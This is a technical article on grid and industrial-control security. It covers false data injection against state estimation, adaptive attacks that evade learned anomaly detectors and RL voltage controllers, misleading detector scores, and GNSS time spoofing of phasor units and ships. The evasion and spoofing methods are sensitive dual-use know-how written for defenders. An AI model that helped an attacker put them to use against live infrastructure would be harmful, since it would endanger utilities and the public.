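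The curvature protects the operator only until the attacker learns the shape of the surface. Xiao and Weng show that an attacker can do this knowing the textbook form of the AC equations but not the values for the particular grid. They trained a neural network on 1,440 past snapshots of each of six test networks with 14 to 200 buses. The simulations used real demand profiles from a Pittsburgh utility and meter noise of 2%. With the threshold at its usual 5% false-alarm setting, genuine readings should pass 95% of the time. The false readings passed 95.1% of the time, so the check could not distinguish them from genuine ones. When they made the falsification ten times smaller, 97.0% passed, and when they made it three times larger, 92.4% still did.

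The attack became less reliable as the researchers cut the number of past snapshots towards 144. In a test on the 14-bus network, they also limited how many readings the attacker could change. As they lowered this limit, the success rate fell slowly, then sharply below a critical level. Utilities often send measurement records to outside analytics companies, and a leaked archive may now be as damaging as a leaked network diagram. Knowing which lines connect which buses also made the attacker's training much faster on large grids, and some of that information is already public.

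### Looking for small lies

In the three-bus grid, P12 + P23 − P13 should contain only meter noise. A larger grid has many such combinations, which together form a null space. A detector can learn them from past readings and flag any value larger than noise, even when the operator's copy of H is out of date.

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment for Detection of Low-Magnitude False Data Injection*, built a detector of this kind for attacks small enough to pass as measurement noise. Some changes in the grid's state barely affect the meter readings. For example, the voltage angle across a high-reactance line can change considerably while the power flow hardly changes. In their 14-bus simulation, an attacker used such changes to shift the estimated state by more than 5% without noticeably raising the residual. Ordinary data preparation rescales each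 meter's readings separately, which distorts the physical relationships between them and can hide traces of an attack. The new method rescales each snapshot by a single factor, which preserves relationships such as P12 + P23 = P13.

The detector identified the attack periods on networks of 14, 30, 57 and 118 buses. Four machine-learning detectors missed attacks or raised false alarms in at least some of the tests on these networks. The first detector worked up to a noise level of about 0.01 per unit, which the researchers consider typical of phasor measurement units, which measure voltage angles directly. At noise of about 0.08 or more, an attacker could shift the state by 5% without detection. The researchers also removed meters and measured the F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector. On the 14-bus network, the score fell by less than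 0.2 with up to five meters missing, but averaged just under 0.71 with ten missing. The 118-bus network could lose over 130 meters before the score fell by 0.2.

This is consistent with the result on residual tests, a paper Xiao and Weng also worked on. An attack that satisfies a = Hc exactly leaves nothing in the null space for a detector to find. Li and colleagues' detector relies instead on the attacker making small errors. Someone who learns the grid from noisy records gets its rules slightly wrong, and the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of snapshots. They calculate that the attacker needs a more precise picture of the grid than the defender does. The defender loses that advantage against an insider who has the exact network model. The detector must also relearn its combinations after a significant change in the network's layout, and its scores were noisier under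 the full AC equations.

The researchers estimate that a 5% error in the state could cause a mismatch of over 10% in loads that vary with voltage, which would disturb frequency control and dispatch. They didn't simulate those later effects, so the figure is only a rough guide to the damage.

### Protecting enough meters

If the operator authenticates P12 and P13 in the three-bus grid, an attacker can change only P23. But P23 must equal P13 − P12, so any false value would be inconsistent with the authenticated readings. More generally, Bobba, Rogers and colleagues (2010) prove in *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* that protecting a set of basic measurements is necessary and sufficient to detect these attacks. A basic set determines every unknown angle using exactly as many readings as there are unknowns.

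Which meters the operator protects matters as much as how many. Authenticating the meters at both ends of line 1–2 also gives two protected readings, but both measure the same flow, and neither depends on the angle at bus 3. An attacker could raise P13 to 0.6 and P23 to 0.4 and pass the test.

Dán and Sandberg calculated how much protection two test networks need. The 14-bus network needs 13 of its 54 measurements protected. Since one RTU handles all the readings at its bus, protecting four of the 14 RTUs is also enough if they are the right four, such as those at buses 2, 6, 7 and 9. The set at buses 2, 8, 10 and 13 also has a member at or next to every bus, but it still allows an attack that uses three RTUs and eight measurements. On the 118-bus network, their methods required protecting 34 to 37 RTUs.

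Protecting a single meter achieved little on either network. Attacks requiring little effort remained possible until almost all RTUs were protected, so an operator who pays for half the programme gets much less than half the benefit. Fully protecting one region of the grid may be better than spreading the equipment thinly over all of it, at least if the operator's most important automated decisions depend on that region.

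Even a complete set of protected meters has weaknesses. When line 1–3 is out for maintenance, its authenticated meter reads zero and gives no information about bus 3, so an attacker can falsify P23. The operator therefore needs a few extra protected meters and should recheck the set for each planned outage. Small changes can also go undetected. If the attacker changes P23 by less than about 0.03, the test total stays below the threshold and each estimated flow shifts by up to 0.01, or 1 MW. Liu and colleagues analysed attacks that exploit this tolerance for ordinary meter error, and found in simulations that larger grids allow larger errors. Authentication also does not help when someone interferes with the sensor itself, as with the thermometer warmed in a hand.

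### Measuring angles directly

Bobba and colleagues also consider checking selected angles independently, which a phasor measurement unit can do. In the three-bus case, a unit at bus 2 would measure an angle of −0.02, while the false estimate is −0.05, a difference far larger than normal phasor noise. A few units can cover the places where the operator can't authenticate the older meters.

Phasor units are a useful check only if the attacker can't reach them. If their readings travel to the estimator over the same network as the other measurements, each reading adds a row to the measurement matrix H and gives the attacker one more number to change. Li and colleagues assume by default that the attacker controls every phasor unit on the grid. The units also rely on satellite time to compare angles, so a falsified clock can produce a false angle without any access to the network. An operator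 should send phasor data over a separate link and compare it with the finished estimate before any model acts on the estimate.

### Replayed readings

An attacker can avoid all this mathematics by recording genuine readings and playing them back later. Each recorded snapshot still passes a residual test because it was consistent with the laws of electricity when the meters took it. The attacker needs no model of the system, as Ahmed et al. (2022) explain in *A practical physical watermarking approach to detect replay attacks*. The best-known case is Stuxnet, the malware that attacked centrifuges in Iranian uranium enrichment plants. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues report in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems* that Stuxnet used a replay attack to help hide the damage.

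Physical watermarking, which Mo and Sinopoli proposed in 2009, defends against replay. The controller adds a small, secret, random variation to its commands, and the operator checks that the sensors show its effects. For example, an operator could vary its battery's output by up to 1 MW in a random pattern and look for the same pattern in the substation's power flow. A recording from the day before would not match the current pattern. Time stamps on authenticated messages also expose a replay, but an intruder inside the device that stamps and signs the readings can put a new time on an old value. With watermarking, that intruder would still have to guess how the equipment responded to a signal it could not read.

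The variation makes control worse. Weerakkody and colleagues simulated four connected water tanks with two pumps and measured the control cost, a score that usually combines errors in the water level with pumping effort. In the replay attack they present in detail, the watermark raised that score by 30%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. A stronger watermark made detection more likely but worsened control. The 30% figure applies only to that simulated plant, but few operators would accept a similar increase all year round. They could instead run the watermark at random times, though a short replay between those times might go unnoticed. Ahmed et al. add that much of the earlier work was theoretical and hard to apply in digital controllers.

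A watermark does little against false data injection, because an attacker who adds Hc to live readings leaves the system's true response to the watermark in place. *Revisiting a Watermark Based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber Physical Attacks* similarly concludes that the original scheme detects attackers who eavesdrop but fails against those who also work out how the system behaves. Weerakkody and colleagues, including Sinopoli, agree that watermarking fails when the attacker knows the model and the false data doesn't depend on the defender's commands. However, they cite other work in which it caught some attackers who knew the model.

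### Changing the grid under the attacker

If the attacker depends on knowing H, the operator can try to change H. This is called moving-target defence, and on a power grid it can mean altering the reactance of some lines with equipment installed for the purpose. Li and colleagues give the calculation for a three-bus grid like the one above, although they use it to show why a detector must relearn its rules and not to propose a defence. If the reactance of line 1–2 falls from 0.1 to 0.05, the consistency rule becomes

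0.5 × P12 + P23 = P13

With the same generation and demand, the true flows become P12 = 0.24, P23 = 0.34 and P13 = 0.46. An attacker who hasn't noticed the change and still adds 0.3 to P12 and subtracts 0.3 from P23 breaks the rule by 0.15, enough to set off the alarm.

Other false data would still go undetected after the same change. Suppose the attacker adds 0.1 to both P13 and P23, which falsifies the angle at bus 3. The altered readings satisfy both the old rule and the new one, because neither reading involves line 1–2. To detect them, the operator has to alter another line as well. The operator should therefore work out in advance which false data each planned change would expose, just as it would when choosing which meters to protect.

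The change also moves power onto different lines, here an extra 4 MW on line 1–2, and the new pattern may waste more energy or leave less spare capacity. The operator must update its own estimator with the new value immediately, or the estimator will raise a false alarm. Any AI model trained on the old flows may also become less accurate. If the operator changes the grid only once, an attacker who keeps listening can learn the new rule. Weerakkody and colleagues identify this weakness in one-time changes generally.

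Another proposal is to attach an extra physical system with its own sensors to the plant and constantly change that system's behaviour according to a secret sequence. The extra readings then work much like a message authentication code, a short tag made with a shared secret key. In the simulated water tanks, with two extra sensors, an attacker who knew only the statistics of the sequence was easy to detect, even when the disturbance was small, but one who knew the sequence itself could change the water levels significantly without being detected. The whole sequence is generated from a short starting number, the seed, so the operator has to guard and replace the seed like any other key.

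## Testing machine-learning detectors against an attacker who adapts

Residual tests use equations that an engineer can write down. Many plants have no complete set of such equations, and on a grid an attacker whose false data satisfy them can pass the test. A learned detector uses the plant's own history instead. It might flag a pump for running at full speed on a Sunday night because the pump has never done so before, although no law of physics forbids it. Such detectors often score very well on recorded attacks, but the people who staged those attacks were rarely trying to fool the detector being tested.

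### How a learned detector decides

Engineers first record the plant while it runs normally. They then train a model either to predict each reading from earlier ones or to reconstruct the current readings, which means compressing them into a few numbers and rebuilding them. A network that reconstructs its input is called an autoencoder. Because the model has practised only on normal data, it tends to make larger errors on anything else. The detector averages the squared errors over all n readings:

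error = (1/n) Σ (x̂ᵢ − xᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is a reading and x̂ᵢ is the model's version of it. The detector raises an alarm if the error exceeds a threshold, which engineers usually set from normal data. This method assumes that the recorded data is clean. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) compares eleven detectors whose training data was contaminated, which is a data-poisoning problem.

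Suppose a pumping station reports pump speed, flow, pressure and tank fill rate, each scaled from 0 to 1. In normal operation all four rise and fall together, so a simple model can rebuild each reading as the average of the four. The alarm threshold is 0.01. An intruder opens a drain valve, and the tank fills slowly while the other three readings stay at 0.9.

| Fill rate reported | Error | Result |
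|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (true) | 0.12 | Alarm |
| 0.5 (replayed from the day before) | 0.03 | Alarm |
| 0.8 (chosen to suit the other readings) | 0.002 | Passes |

Any false value above about 0.67 would pass. The intruder can find such a value without a copy of the detector, because a week of recorded readings shows that the four move together.

### Imitating a normal plant

In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019) tested adaptive attacks on detectors for water systems. One attacker had access to the detector and adjusted readings until the detector's reconstruction error fell. The other had access only to recorded data and trained a separate autoencoder to turn abnormal readings into normal-looking ones. This attacker never queried the real detector, because a failed attempt could raise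 an alarm.

On data from a water-distribution testbed, the detector's recall (the share of attacked readings it flagged) fell from 0.68 to 0.12 when an attacker altered four of 82 sensors. Replaying old readings increased alarms unless the attacker controlled at least 95% of the readings, for the same reason that the replayed fill rate fails in the pumping station. The imitation attack also worked on detectors with other designs, and the researchers ran it in real time on a physical testbed. It weakened as the attacker lost access to sensors, so authenticating some of the links can help a detector even without improving the model.

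A year later, two members of the same group, Erba and Tippenhauer (2020), found in *No Need to Know Physics* that an attacker may not need to imitate the plant well. They fooled three of four published detectors with crude artificial signals. In some cases a constant value was enough to bring recall to zero, although a person watching the screen could have spotted it. They trace the fourth detector's resilience to the properties it checks, such as whether sensors agree with each other and whether each reading follows plausibly from the last. Some attacks succeeded against detectors that, by their published designs, should have caught them, so a buyer has to test for these properties rather than rely on a description.

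Learned detectors can still improve on older methods. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) found that, in a simulated fluoridation process, a learned detector called PASAD was more reliable than CUSUM, a traditional test that adds up small deviations over time. The simulated attacker worked from a model of the plant and did not respond to PASAD. This matters because PASAD examines each sensor separately and so cannot detect when two sensors disagree, as Erba and Tippenhauer point out.

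Other detectors monitor network traffic instead of measurements. They typically group messages into time windows and compute statistics for each window, so an attacker can try to manipulate which window a message falls in. For example, if a detector raises an alarm at 100 messages in a ten-second window, a burst of 120 triggers it when they all fall in one window but not when they are split evenly between two. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, 2026) tests an attack that moves messages across window boundaries while keeping the delays within the traffic's natural variation. The attack does not query the detector or change any message's content. It reduced detection only for attacks with enough messages to redistribute, and other kinds of attack remained almost as detectable as before. An attack that did query the detector succeeded more often, but it needed many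 queries for each window, which an alert operator might notice. A defender can test for this weakness by replaying a recorded attack several times, with the windows starting at a different moment each time.

### The 2026 contest over grid measurements

Power-grid researchers now build attacks with generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces false data and a second is trained to distinguish it from real data. Islam, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid*, added approximate physics to this method. Their attacker has no diagram of the grid and sees only the readings from sensors it has compromised. It uses past readings from those sensors to estimate how power flows respond to voltages and angles. During training, the first network is penalized for false data that departs from those relationships.

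The researchers simulated a 300-bus grid with sensors at 87 buses and a year of real hourly demand from PJM, a US grid operator. They tested the attack against ten learned detectors, with the attacker controlling 10%, 30%, 60% or all of the sensors. On average, 84% of the false data got past the detectors, compared with 57% for the next best of eight attacks. With only nine sensors compromised, 82% still got past.

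Three of the detectors were physics-informed, meaning they also received a measure of how well the readings fit the full AC equations. This helped greatly against cruder attacks. One older attack got past an ordinary graph-based detector 90% of the time but got past its physics-informed version only 12% of the time. The new attack still got past the best physics-informed detector 74% of the time.

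The detectors' training included examples of all eight attacks, while the attacker had no access to the detectors, so the result may understate what a better-informed attacker could do. However, a detector trained on this attack alone might do better. The attack misplaced about 22% of demand, or 4.1 GW, by making some buses appear to use more power and others less. These errors mostly cancelled, leaving the total wrong by only about 15 MW, which would make the attack hard to see in the total. The likely damage is also uncertain, because the researchers did not simulate how dispatch would have responded to the false data.

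Liu, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks*, found that some false data generated by deep learning contains too little random meter error. A network trained to reproduce past measurements learns the predictable part and leaves out most of the error. The usual residual test misses this because it flags only totals that are too high. In their 14-bus grid with 41 spare readings, genuine data gave a typical test total of 40, while three kinds of generated attack gave 2 to 10.

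The researchers added a lower threshold to the test, so it also raises an alarm when readings agree suspiciously well. On the 14-bus and 118-bus grids this caught 89% to 99% of the attacks, with false alarms on about 4% of honest snapshots. The ordinary test caught at most 5%. Three standard outlier detectors caught no more than about 6%, because they flag data unusually far from the centre and the attack data was unusually close to it. An operator can add the lower threshold at almost no cost, but must calibrate it on its own meters. In one series of tests, detection fell from nearly 100% to 70% when errors were correlated across meters.

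The lower threshold works on attacks that replace the readings. Islam and colleagues' attack adds false amounts to real readings, which leaves much of the natural noise in place, and neither team tried the new test on it. Liu, Wu and Liu also exclude attackers who adapt to the test. Stopping the generator's training early did not reliably get past both thresholds, but an attacker who knew about the lower threshold could try to add realistic noise back.

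Another approach is to make the estimate harder to distort. Falas, Asprou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Without Adversarial Training*, replaced the usual least-squares state estimator with a neural network. Training penalizes the network for missing the true voltages and for breaking the AC power equations, and adjusts the balance between these two penalties as the network learns. On a 118-bus grid, its average error under attack was 55% lower than that of a version with a fixed balance. It had trained only on clean data, so this is evidence that it can cope with unfamiliar attacks. However, its error rose by 71% when the researchers required the attacks to match normal residuals more closely. They designed the attacks against the grid's equations, not the network, so an attacker who studied the network might find more damaging ones.

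In *Pseudo-Feature Padding*, Riya, Hoque and colleagues (2026) tried to confuse the attacker with extra inputs. For each set of readings, their method finds the inputs that matter least to the detector, draws random values that resemble them and adds these values to the real readings. The attacker in their tests knows the detector and its training data but not that the padding exists.

| Defence | Share of attacks detected, across four grids |
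|---|---|
| Plain neural network | 30–40% |
| Training on examples of attacks | 59–64% |
| Padding with zeros | 93–95% |
| Padding with random pseudo-features | 92–96% |

Padding with zeros did about as well as the more elaborate method, which suggests that most of the benefit came from the attacker preparing for the wrong input. The researchers expect random padding to hold up better once an attacker knows about it, but they leave adaptive attacks for later work. Until someone tests those attacks, an operator should assume that the 92–96% detection rate applies only while the padding stays secret.

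### Explanations that help both sides

An operator who receives an alarm will want to know why. Explanation tools show which inputs contributed most to a model's output, for example that the fill rate accounted for most of the error at the pumping station. An intruder who reads the same explanation learns which reading to falsify next.

Sánchez Collado (2026), in *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids*, a dissertation at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, tested whether explanations of a model's decisions help an attacker. The tests covered intrusion detectors, industrial vision systems and models that classify power-quality problems. The explanations reduced the attacker's uncertainty and helped the attacker find changes that evaded detection. They also made data poisoning more efficient and helped an attacker copy models. The dissertation argues that European transparency rules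 may increase this risk, because auditors and system integrators could receive explanations that previously stayed inside the control room.

Removing the explanations would make genuine faults harder to diagnose. It is better to restrict and log access to them, as with control programs, and to avoid sending detailed scores to suppliers who only need to know that an alarm occurred. Sánchez Collado also evaluated a moving-target defence that spreads a detector's reliance over more inputs, so that knowing the most important one is less useful to an attacker. The defence improved robustness without much extra computing. An operator using this defence should still give testers the explanations, since a real intruder may have them.

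### Misleading a learned controller

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, usually in a simulation that rewards good results. A voltage controller trained this way may be able to switch capacitor banks, adjust transformers and charge batteries. If an attacker makes a normal voltage look low, the controller may respond as trained, sending genuine commands that raise the actual voltage above the limit.

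*Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (Chung and Zhang, 2026) tested attacks on a voltage controller in a simulated 123-bus distribution network. The attacker had full access to the controller and could change each voltage reading by up to 10%. Over 50 simulated days with unaltered readings, the controller produced 650 voltage violations, meaning voltages more than 5% from nominal. An attack that calculated its changes in one step raised this to 3,000, and one that refined them over 20 steps raised it to 5,437.

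The one-step attack caused fewer violations but reduced the controller's average reward more. The reward also counts energy losses and equipment switching, so an operator who judged safety by reward alone would have ranked the attacks in the wrong order.

The researchers then trained new controllers on falsified readings. A controller trained against the 20-step attack had no violations under either attack, while one trained against the one-step attack still had 257 under the 20-step attack. The test attacks used the same methods and the same 10% limit as the training attacks, so the results don't show how well the controllers would withstand a different kind of attacker. However, 10% is twice the permitted voltage deviation, and a separate plausibility check might catch changes that large before the controller acts on them.

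Testing against an attacker with full access to the model also assumes a lot about what the attacker can obtain. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) sets out a broader test for a learned grid controller, using random noise, an attacker who has the model and an attacker who does not. Comparing the results for the two attackers shows how much the controller's safety depends on keeping the model secret.

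### What a false-alarm rate means over a year

A detector that makes one decision a minute makes 525,600 a year. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it will raise about 526 false alarms. If one real attack occurs that year and the detector has a 95% chance of catching it, only about one alarm in 550 will be real.

Attacks make up a much larger share of the data researchers commonly use. SWaT, a small water-treatment plant built for research, ran normally for seven days and under attack for four. According to *SRLR* (2025), about 12% of the points in its test data come from attacks. The last column below shows the same detector on data with that share, assuming it flags 95% of attacked points.

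| False-alarm rate | False alarms a year | Real alarms, with one attack a year | Real alarms, with 12% of points under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26,280 | 1 in about 27,700 | 72% |
| 0.1% | 526 | 1 in about 550 | 99% |
| 0.01% | 53 | 1 in 56 | Over 99.9% |
| 0.0001% | 0.5 | About 2 in 3 | Over 99.99% |

A supplier could therefore truthfully report that 99% of a detector's alarms were real, and the buyer could still find that almost all its alarms in use are false. Most of the grid studies above set their thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate. That is convenient for comparing methods, but a detector making one decision a minute would raise 72 false alarms a day.

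If an engineer needs half an hour to investigate each alarm, 526 false alarms will take about 263 hours a year. A large control room may have the staff for that, but a small waterworks probably doesn't. The operator could raise an alarm only when the error stays high for three minutes in a row, although this would give a real attacker two extra minutes. The rule would almost eliminate false alarms if they were independent, but a stuck sensor or a heatwave can cause the same error minute after minute.

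A detector that raises many false alarms is better used to trigger an automatic second check. The hypothetical grid operator could compare the suspect readings with the separately connected substation meter and call an engineer only if they disagree. It should not let an alarm that is right one time in 550 disconnect the battery.

### Scores that flatter a detector

Many published scores use point adjustment, which credits a detector with catching a whole attack if it flags any moment of it. The reasoning is that one alarm may be enough to alert the operator. In an example from *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), the adjustment raises the F1 score of the same predictions from 0.32 to 0.85.

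Point adjustment can also give random guessing a high score. Suppose a test lasts 10,000 minutes and contains four attacks of 300 minutes each. A detector that ignores the data and raises an alarm in a random 1% of minutes has a 95% chance of hitting any given attack, and about an 82% chance of hitting all four. When it hits all four, point adjustment counts all 1,200 attacked minutes as detected, against about 88 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.96. Without the adjustment, its F1 is about 0.02. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) notes that random guessing has in some cases beaten leading detectors on point-adjusted F1.

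If one warning per attack is enough, *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) recommends a composite score, which combines the share of attacks detected with the share of individual alarms that are correct. In the example above, the random detector would find all four attacks, but only 12% of its alarms would be correct. Another option is to count an attack as detected only if an alarm comes within a set time of the attack's start. The operator can base that time on the physics of the plant, such as how long a tank takes to overflow.

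Repeated attempts can distort the replacement scores too. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested random detectors on six benchmark collections. With a single run, none of the replacement scores was easy to inflate. When Lyu reported the best of three runs, the random detector reached at least 90% of the best real detector's score on a quarter of the data series, using a measure called affiliation-F1. Scores based on ROC curves, which compare detections with false alarms at every threshold, took about nine to eleven runs to reach that level. Scores based on precision and recall hardly changed on most of the data. A buyer should therefore ask how many versions the supplier tried and ask to see the results of all of them.

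### A test procedure

The operator should run these tests on recorded data, in a simulator or on a separate copy of the system, and never by falsifying the readings of live equipment.

1. Write down what counts as a pass before the test. The invented operator might require an alarm within ten minutes for any falsification that shifts the battery's output by 20 MW, with no more than one false alarm a week. At one decision a minute, that allows a false-alarm rate of about 0.01%.
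2. Train the detector and set its threshold on one period, then test it on a later one that includes another season, maintenance work and at least one unusual day. If the supplier says it will work elsewhere, test it on another plant as well. Shuffling minutes from the same week between training and test data makes the task too easy.
3. Begin with simple attacks, including constant values, random noise and replayed readings. Erba and Tippenhauer's results show that a detector with good published scores can fail even these.
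4. Give a separate team the detector, its threshold, any explanations it produces and several weeks to evade it. Have the team repeat the work with only recorded data, and with access to one sensor, one substation and the whole site. The team should look for false readings that cause physical harm, since a falsification that passes but changes nothing is of little use to an attacker.
5. Score each attack as one event. Report whether the detector caught it, how long that took and what would have happened to the equipment by then. Report false alarms per week alongside.
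6. Put a detector that raises alarms at random through the same scoring. If it does well, change the measure. Report every run, including the bad ones.
7. After any fix, let the team try again with full knowledge of the fix. Repeat the test when the supplier updates the model or engineers change the plant.

The fourth step costs the most, and a small utility may have to share it with others that use the same product. If nobody can pay for it, the operator should treat the detector as a tool for finding faults and careless intruders, and should not relax any other protection because of it.

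## Checking satellite time and position signals

A phasor measurement unit can expose a false state estimate only while its clock is right, and most units take their time from global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as GPS and Europe's Galileo. Ships, lorries and port machinery get their positions from the same satellites, and shipping companies feed those positions to models that predict arrivals and track cargo.

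### Jamming and spoofing

Each satellite carries an atomic clock and broadcasts the time and its position. A receiver records when signals from at least four satellites arrive, then calculates its position and how far off its clock is. The signals are very faint when they reach the ground. *Delay-Aware Semantic Sampling in Power Electronic Systems* (2024) compares receiving one to seeing a 25-watt bulb from 10,000 miles away.

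Jamming drowns satellite signals in noise, leaving the receiver with no time or position. Spoofing is harder to notice because the receiver accepts a false signal and keeps working with the wrong time or position. GPS encrypts its military signal, so outsiders can't predict it, but the civilian format is public so that any manufacturer can build a receiver. An attacker can use that format to generate a matching signal, or can record genuine signals and rebroadcast them late.

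### From microseconds to degrees

A phasor unit measures the angle of a voltage wave by comparing it with a reference wave generated from the unit's clock. An error in the clock shifts the reference, which gives

phase error in degrees = 360 × frequency × time error

At 60 Hz, a clock error of 26.5 microseconds causes a phase angle error of 360 × 60 × 0.0000265, or about 0.57 degrees. The IEEE standard for phasor measurement units allows a total vector error of 1%, meaning that the measured phasor may differ from the true one by up to a hundredth of the true phasor's length. This angle error alone reaches that limit.

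In the three-bus grid, the phasor unit at bus 2 exposed the attack by measuring an angle of −0.02 when the false estimate was −0.05. At 60 Hz, a clock error of 80 microseconds would make its measurement match the false estimate.

Shepard, Humphreys and Fansler (2012) showed in *Evaluation of the vulnerability of phasor measurement units to GPS spoofing attacks* that spoofing can cause errors of this size. Their magazine account, *Going Up Against Time*, describes a test of two phasor units in the same room. One took its time from genuine GPS signals, and the other from a receiver to which the researchers sent counterfeit signals. They spent about ten minutes moving that receiver's clock by only 2 microseconds, then sped up. The second unit exceeded the 1% limit about 11 minutes into the test. Less than four minutes later, its angle was off by about 10 degrees.

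When the researchers removed the false signal, the receiver lost its lock on the satellites and ran on its internal clock for about half an hour. An alarm lit up on its front panel, but the receiver still sent the phasor unit a time signal marked as valid, and the angle error grew to at least 70 degrees. An operator should therefore route the receiver's alarms to the control room and to any model that uses the angles.

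Shepard and colleagues also describe a Mexican transmission link that automatically disconnected hydroelectric generators if the angle between its two ends exceeded 10 degrees. The angle stayed below 7 degrees in normal operation and reached 14 degrees when both main lines failed. A false shift in the measured angle could disconnect healthy generators or hide a real failure, depending on its direction.

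*Open-Source Testbed to Evaluate the Cybersecurity of Phasor Measurement Units* (2022) simulates spoofing by adding a phase shift to phasor data, which tests the software that reads the angles but not the receiver. Baweja (2026), in *A Conditional Timing Protection Level*, analysed a recording from JammerTest 2024, a Norwegian campaign that exposes commercial receivers to live interference. Spoofing moved one receiver's time by 1.01 milliseconds, equivalent to a phase error of 18 degrees at 50 Hz, while the receiver reported an accuracy of 51 nanoseconds or better. This was a positioning receiver, and the timing version has an additional check that the attack would have had to defeat.

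### Noticing a clock that drifts

Comparing satellite time with a second clock may not reveal slow spoofing if that clock is the receiver's internal oscillator. A typical receiver keeps adjusting its oscillator to match the satellites, so if the false time moves slowly enough, the oscillator follows it and the two continue to agree. In the Norwegian recording, this test would have raised an alarm only after the error reached about 993 microseconds, almost its final size.

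Comparing the satellites with one another worked much better. The times calculated from different satellites normally agreed to within about 22 nanoseconds, and Baweja set the alarm at 110 nanoseconds. The disagreement crossed that level about 17 minutes into the attack, about four minutes before the clock error reached its full size. The comparison worked because the spoofing equipment didn't shift every satellite's signal by exactly the same amount. More precise equipment might shift them all equally and avoid setting off the alarm.

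A second clock is a better check if it runs freely and engineers correct it only occasionally, using a source that doesn't rely on the same satellites. The following figures are based on typical rate errors that Provan and Zhu (2026) assume for three kinds of oscillator in *An Inspection Game for Monitor Design Against GNSS Timing Attacks*.

| Oscillator | Error after one hour | Time to reach 26.5 microseconds |
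|---|---|---|
| Temperature-compensated quartz | 1,165 microseconds | 82 seconds |
| Oven-heated quartz | 12 microseconds | 2.3 hours |
| Rubidium | 0.12 microseconds | 9.5 days |

These are standard deviations, so about one clock in three will do worse, and ageing or a change in temperature can add to the error over days. An attacker who shifted satellite time by 1 microsecond a minute would break the phasor limit in under half an hour. An oven-heated oscillator typically drifts by only 0.2 microseconds a minute, so the attack would soon stand out. The cheapest type may drift by 19 microseconds a minute, which would make it useless for this check. It can still keep time through a short gap if the receiver has just measured its rate against clean signals. Baweja estimates an error of under half a microsecond after one minute for the Norwegian receiver.

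When two clocks disagree, the operator knows that one is wrong but not which. A third clock can identify the wrong one if it is independent of the other two. Three satellite receivers on the same roof are not independent, because one transmitter can spoof all of them.

Provan and Zhu studied a harder case, in which a generator has separated from the grid and a controller keeps the two in step so that the breaker between them can close at any moment. The controller compares readings from phasor units on either side of the breaker. If the units' clocks disagree by 0.56 milliseconds on a 50 Hz grid, the controller will hold the generator 10 degrees out of step while reporting a perfect match. Closing the breaker at that angle could damage equipment.

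A slow clock attack in this system may look like an ordinary disturbance, resembling a small change in frequency on the grid side or a change in load on the generator side. Provan and Zhu therefore find the least unusual innocent explanation for the data and measure the evidence for an attack by how unusual that explanation is. They then calculate how often the operator must audit both clocks against an independent source. In their simulated case, weighing the clock and phasor data together let the operator wait up to 8.4 times as long between audits as checking each monitor separately did. The better oscillator was more useful on the grid side. They have not tested the method in the field.

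### How common interference is

*GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from the international airline association IATA, lists every region of the world as exposed. The UN's aviation body, ICAO, recorded 36,253 interference events between January 2023 and September 2024, according to EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* (2026). A separate working group estimated that spoofing affected 41,000 flights in a single month.

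The Baltic is among the places worst affected by satellite navigation disruption. Parsonson (2026) reports in *Polish Institute Reports Continued GNSS Disruption Along Country's North Coast* that Poland's telecoms institute recorded major disruption there on 63% of days in August 2026. Katola (2026) reports in *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* that jamming also forced an airliner approaching Kuopio, in Finland, to climb away and try again. A Danish naval officer mostly blamed Russia for jamming over Stockholm, while an analyst suspected a ship that had switched off its tracker.

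Interference also occurs far from any war. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes an incident on 29 January 2026 involving seven ships approaching the port of Long Beach.

Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, searched the reported positions of more than 367,000 ships from late November 2024 to early February 2025. They found 31 zones where several ships reported impossible movements at the same time and place. The evidence for spoofing was strong in 22 zones, 13 of which matched incidents or conflicts that others had documented. The new zones included the Canary Islands and the Gulf of Mexico. By their strictest measure, 2,663 ships had at least one episode, and the median episode lasted 40 minutes. The true numbers are probably higher, since the method misses false positions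 within 5 km of the expected path and episodes shorter than half an hour.

### Accidents, proven causes and suspicions

In the clearest ship case, which involved no attacker, the bulk carrier Rosco Poplar came within 200 metres of a reef that ships normally pass at about 1,500 metres. gCaptain's *Near Grounding Incident in Great Barrier Reef Attributed to GPS Malfunction* reports that one of the ship's three GPS units began giving a false position, probably because of an antenna fault. The electronic chart, the radars and the ship's own broadcasts all showed that position, so the other two units were no help. The pilot turned away after noticing that a navigation light on the reef was showing red, the colour for danger. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Pilotage competency assurance safety recommendation after near grounding in Great Barrier Reef*, traffic controllers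 ashore had dismissed an odd grounding alert as an error, so they did not warn the ship in time.

The container ship MSC Antonia ran aground near Jeddah on 10 May 2025 and stayed there for more than five weeks. Spoofing is the suspected cause. The day before, ships in the Red Sea had told a British maritime agency about several hours of interference, according to gCaptain. Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025) reports that the ship's broadcasts before the accident placed it some 80 km inland. Raymaker and colleagues found that ships in the same area had broadcast false tracks in January at the same latitude, to five decimal places.

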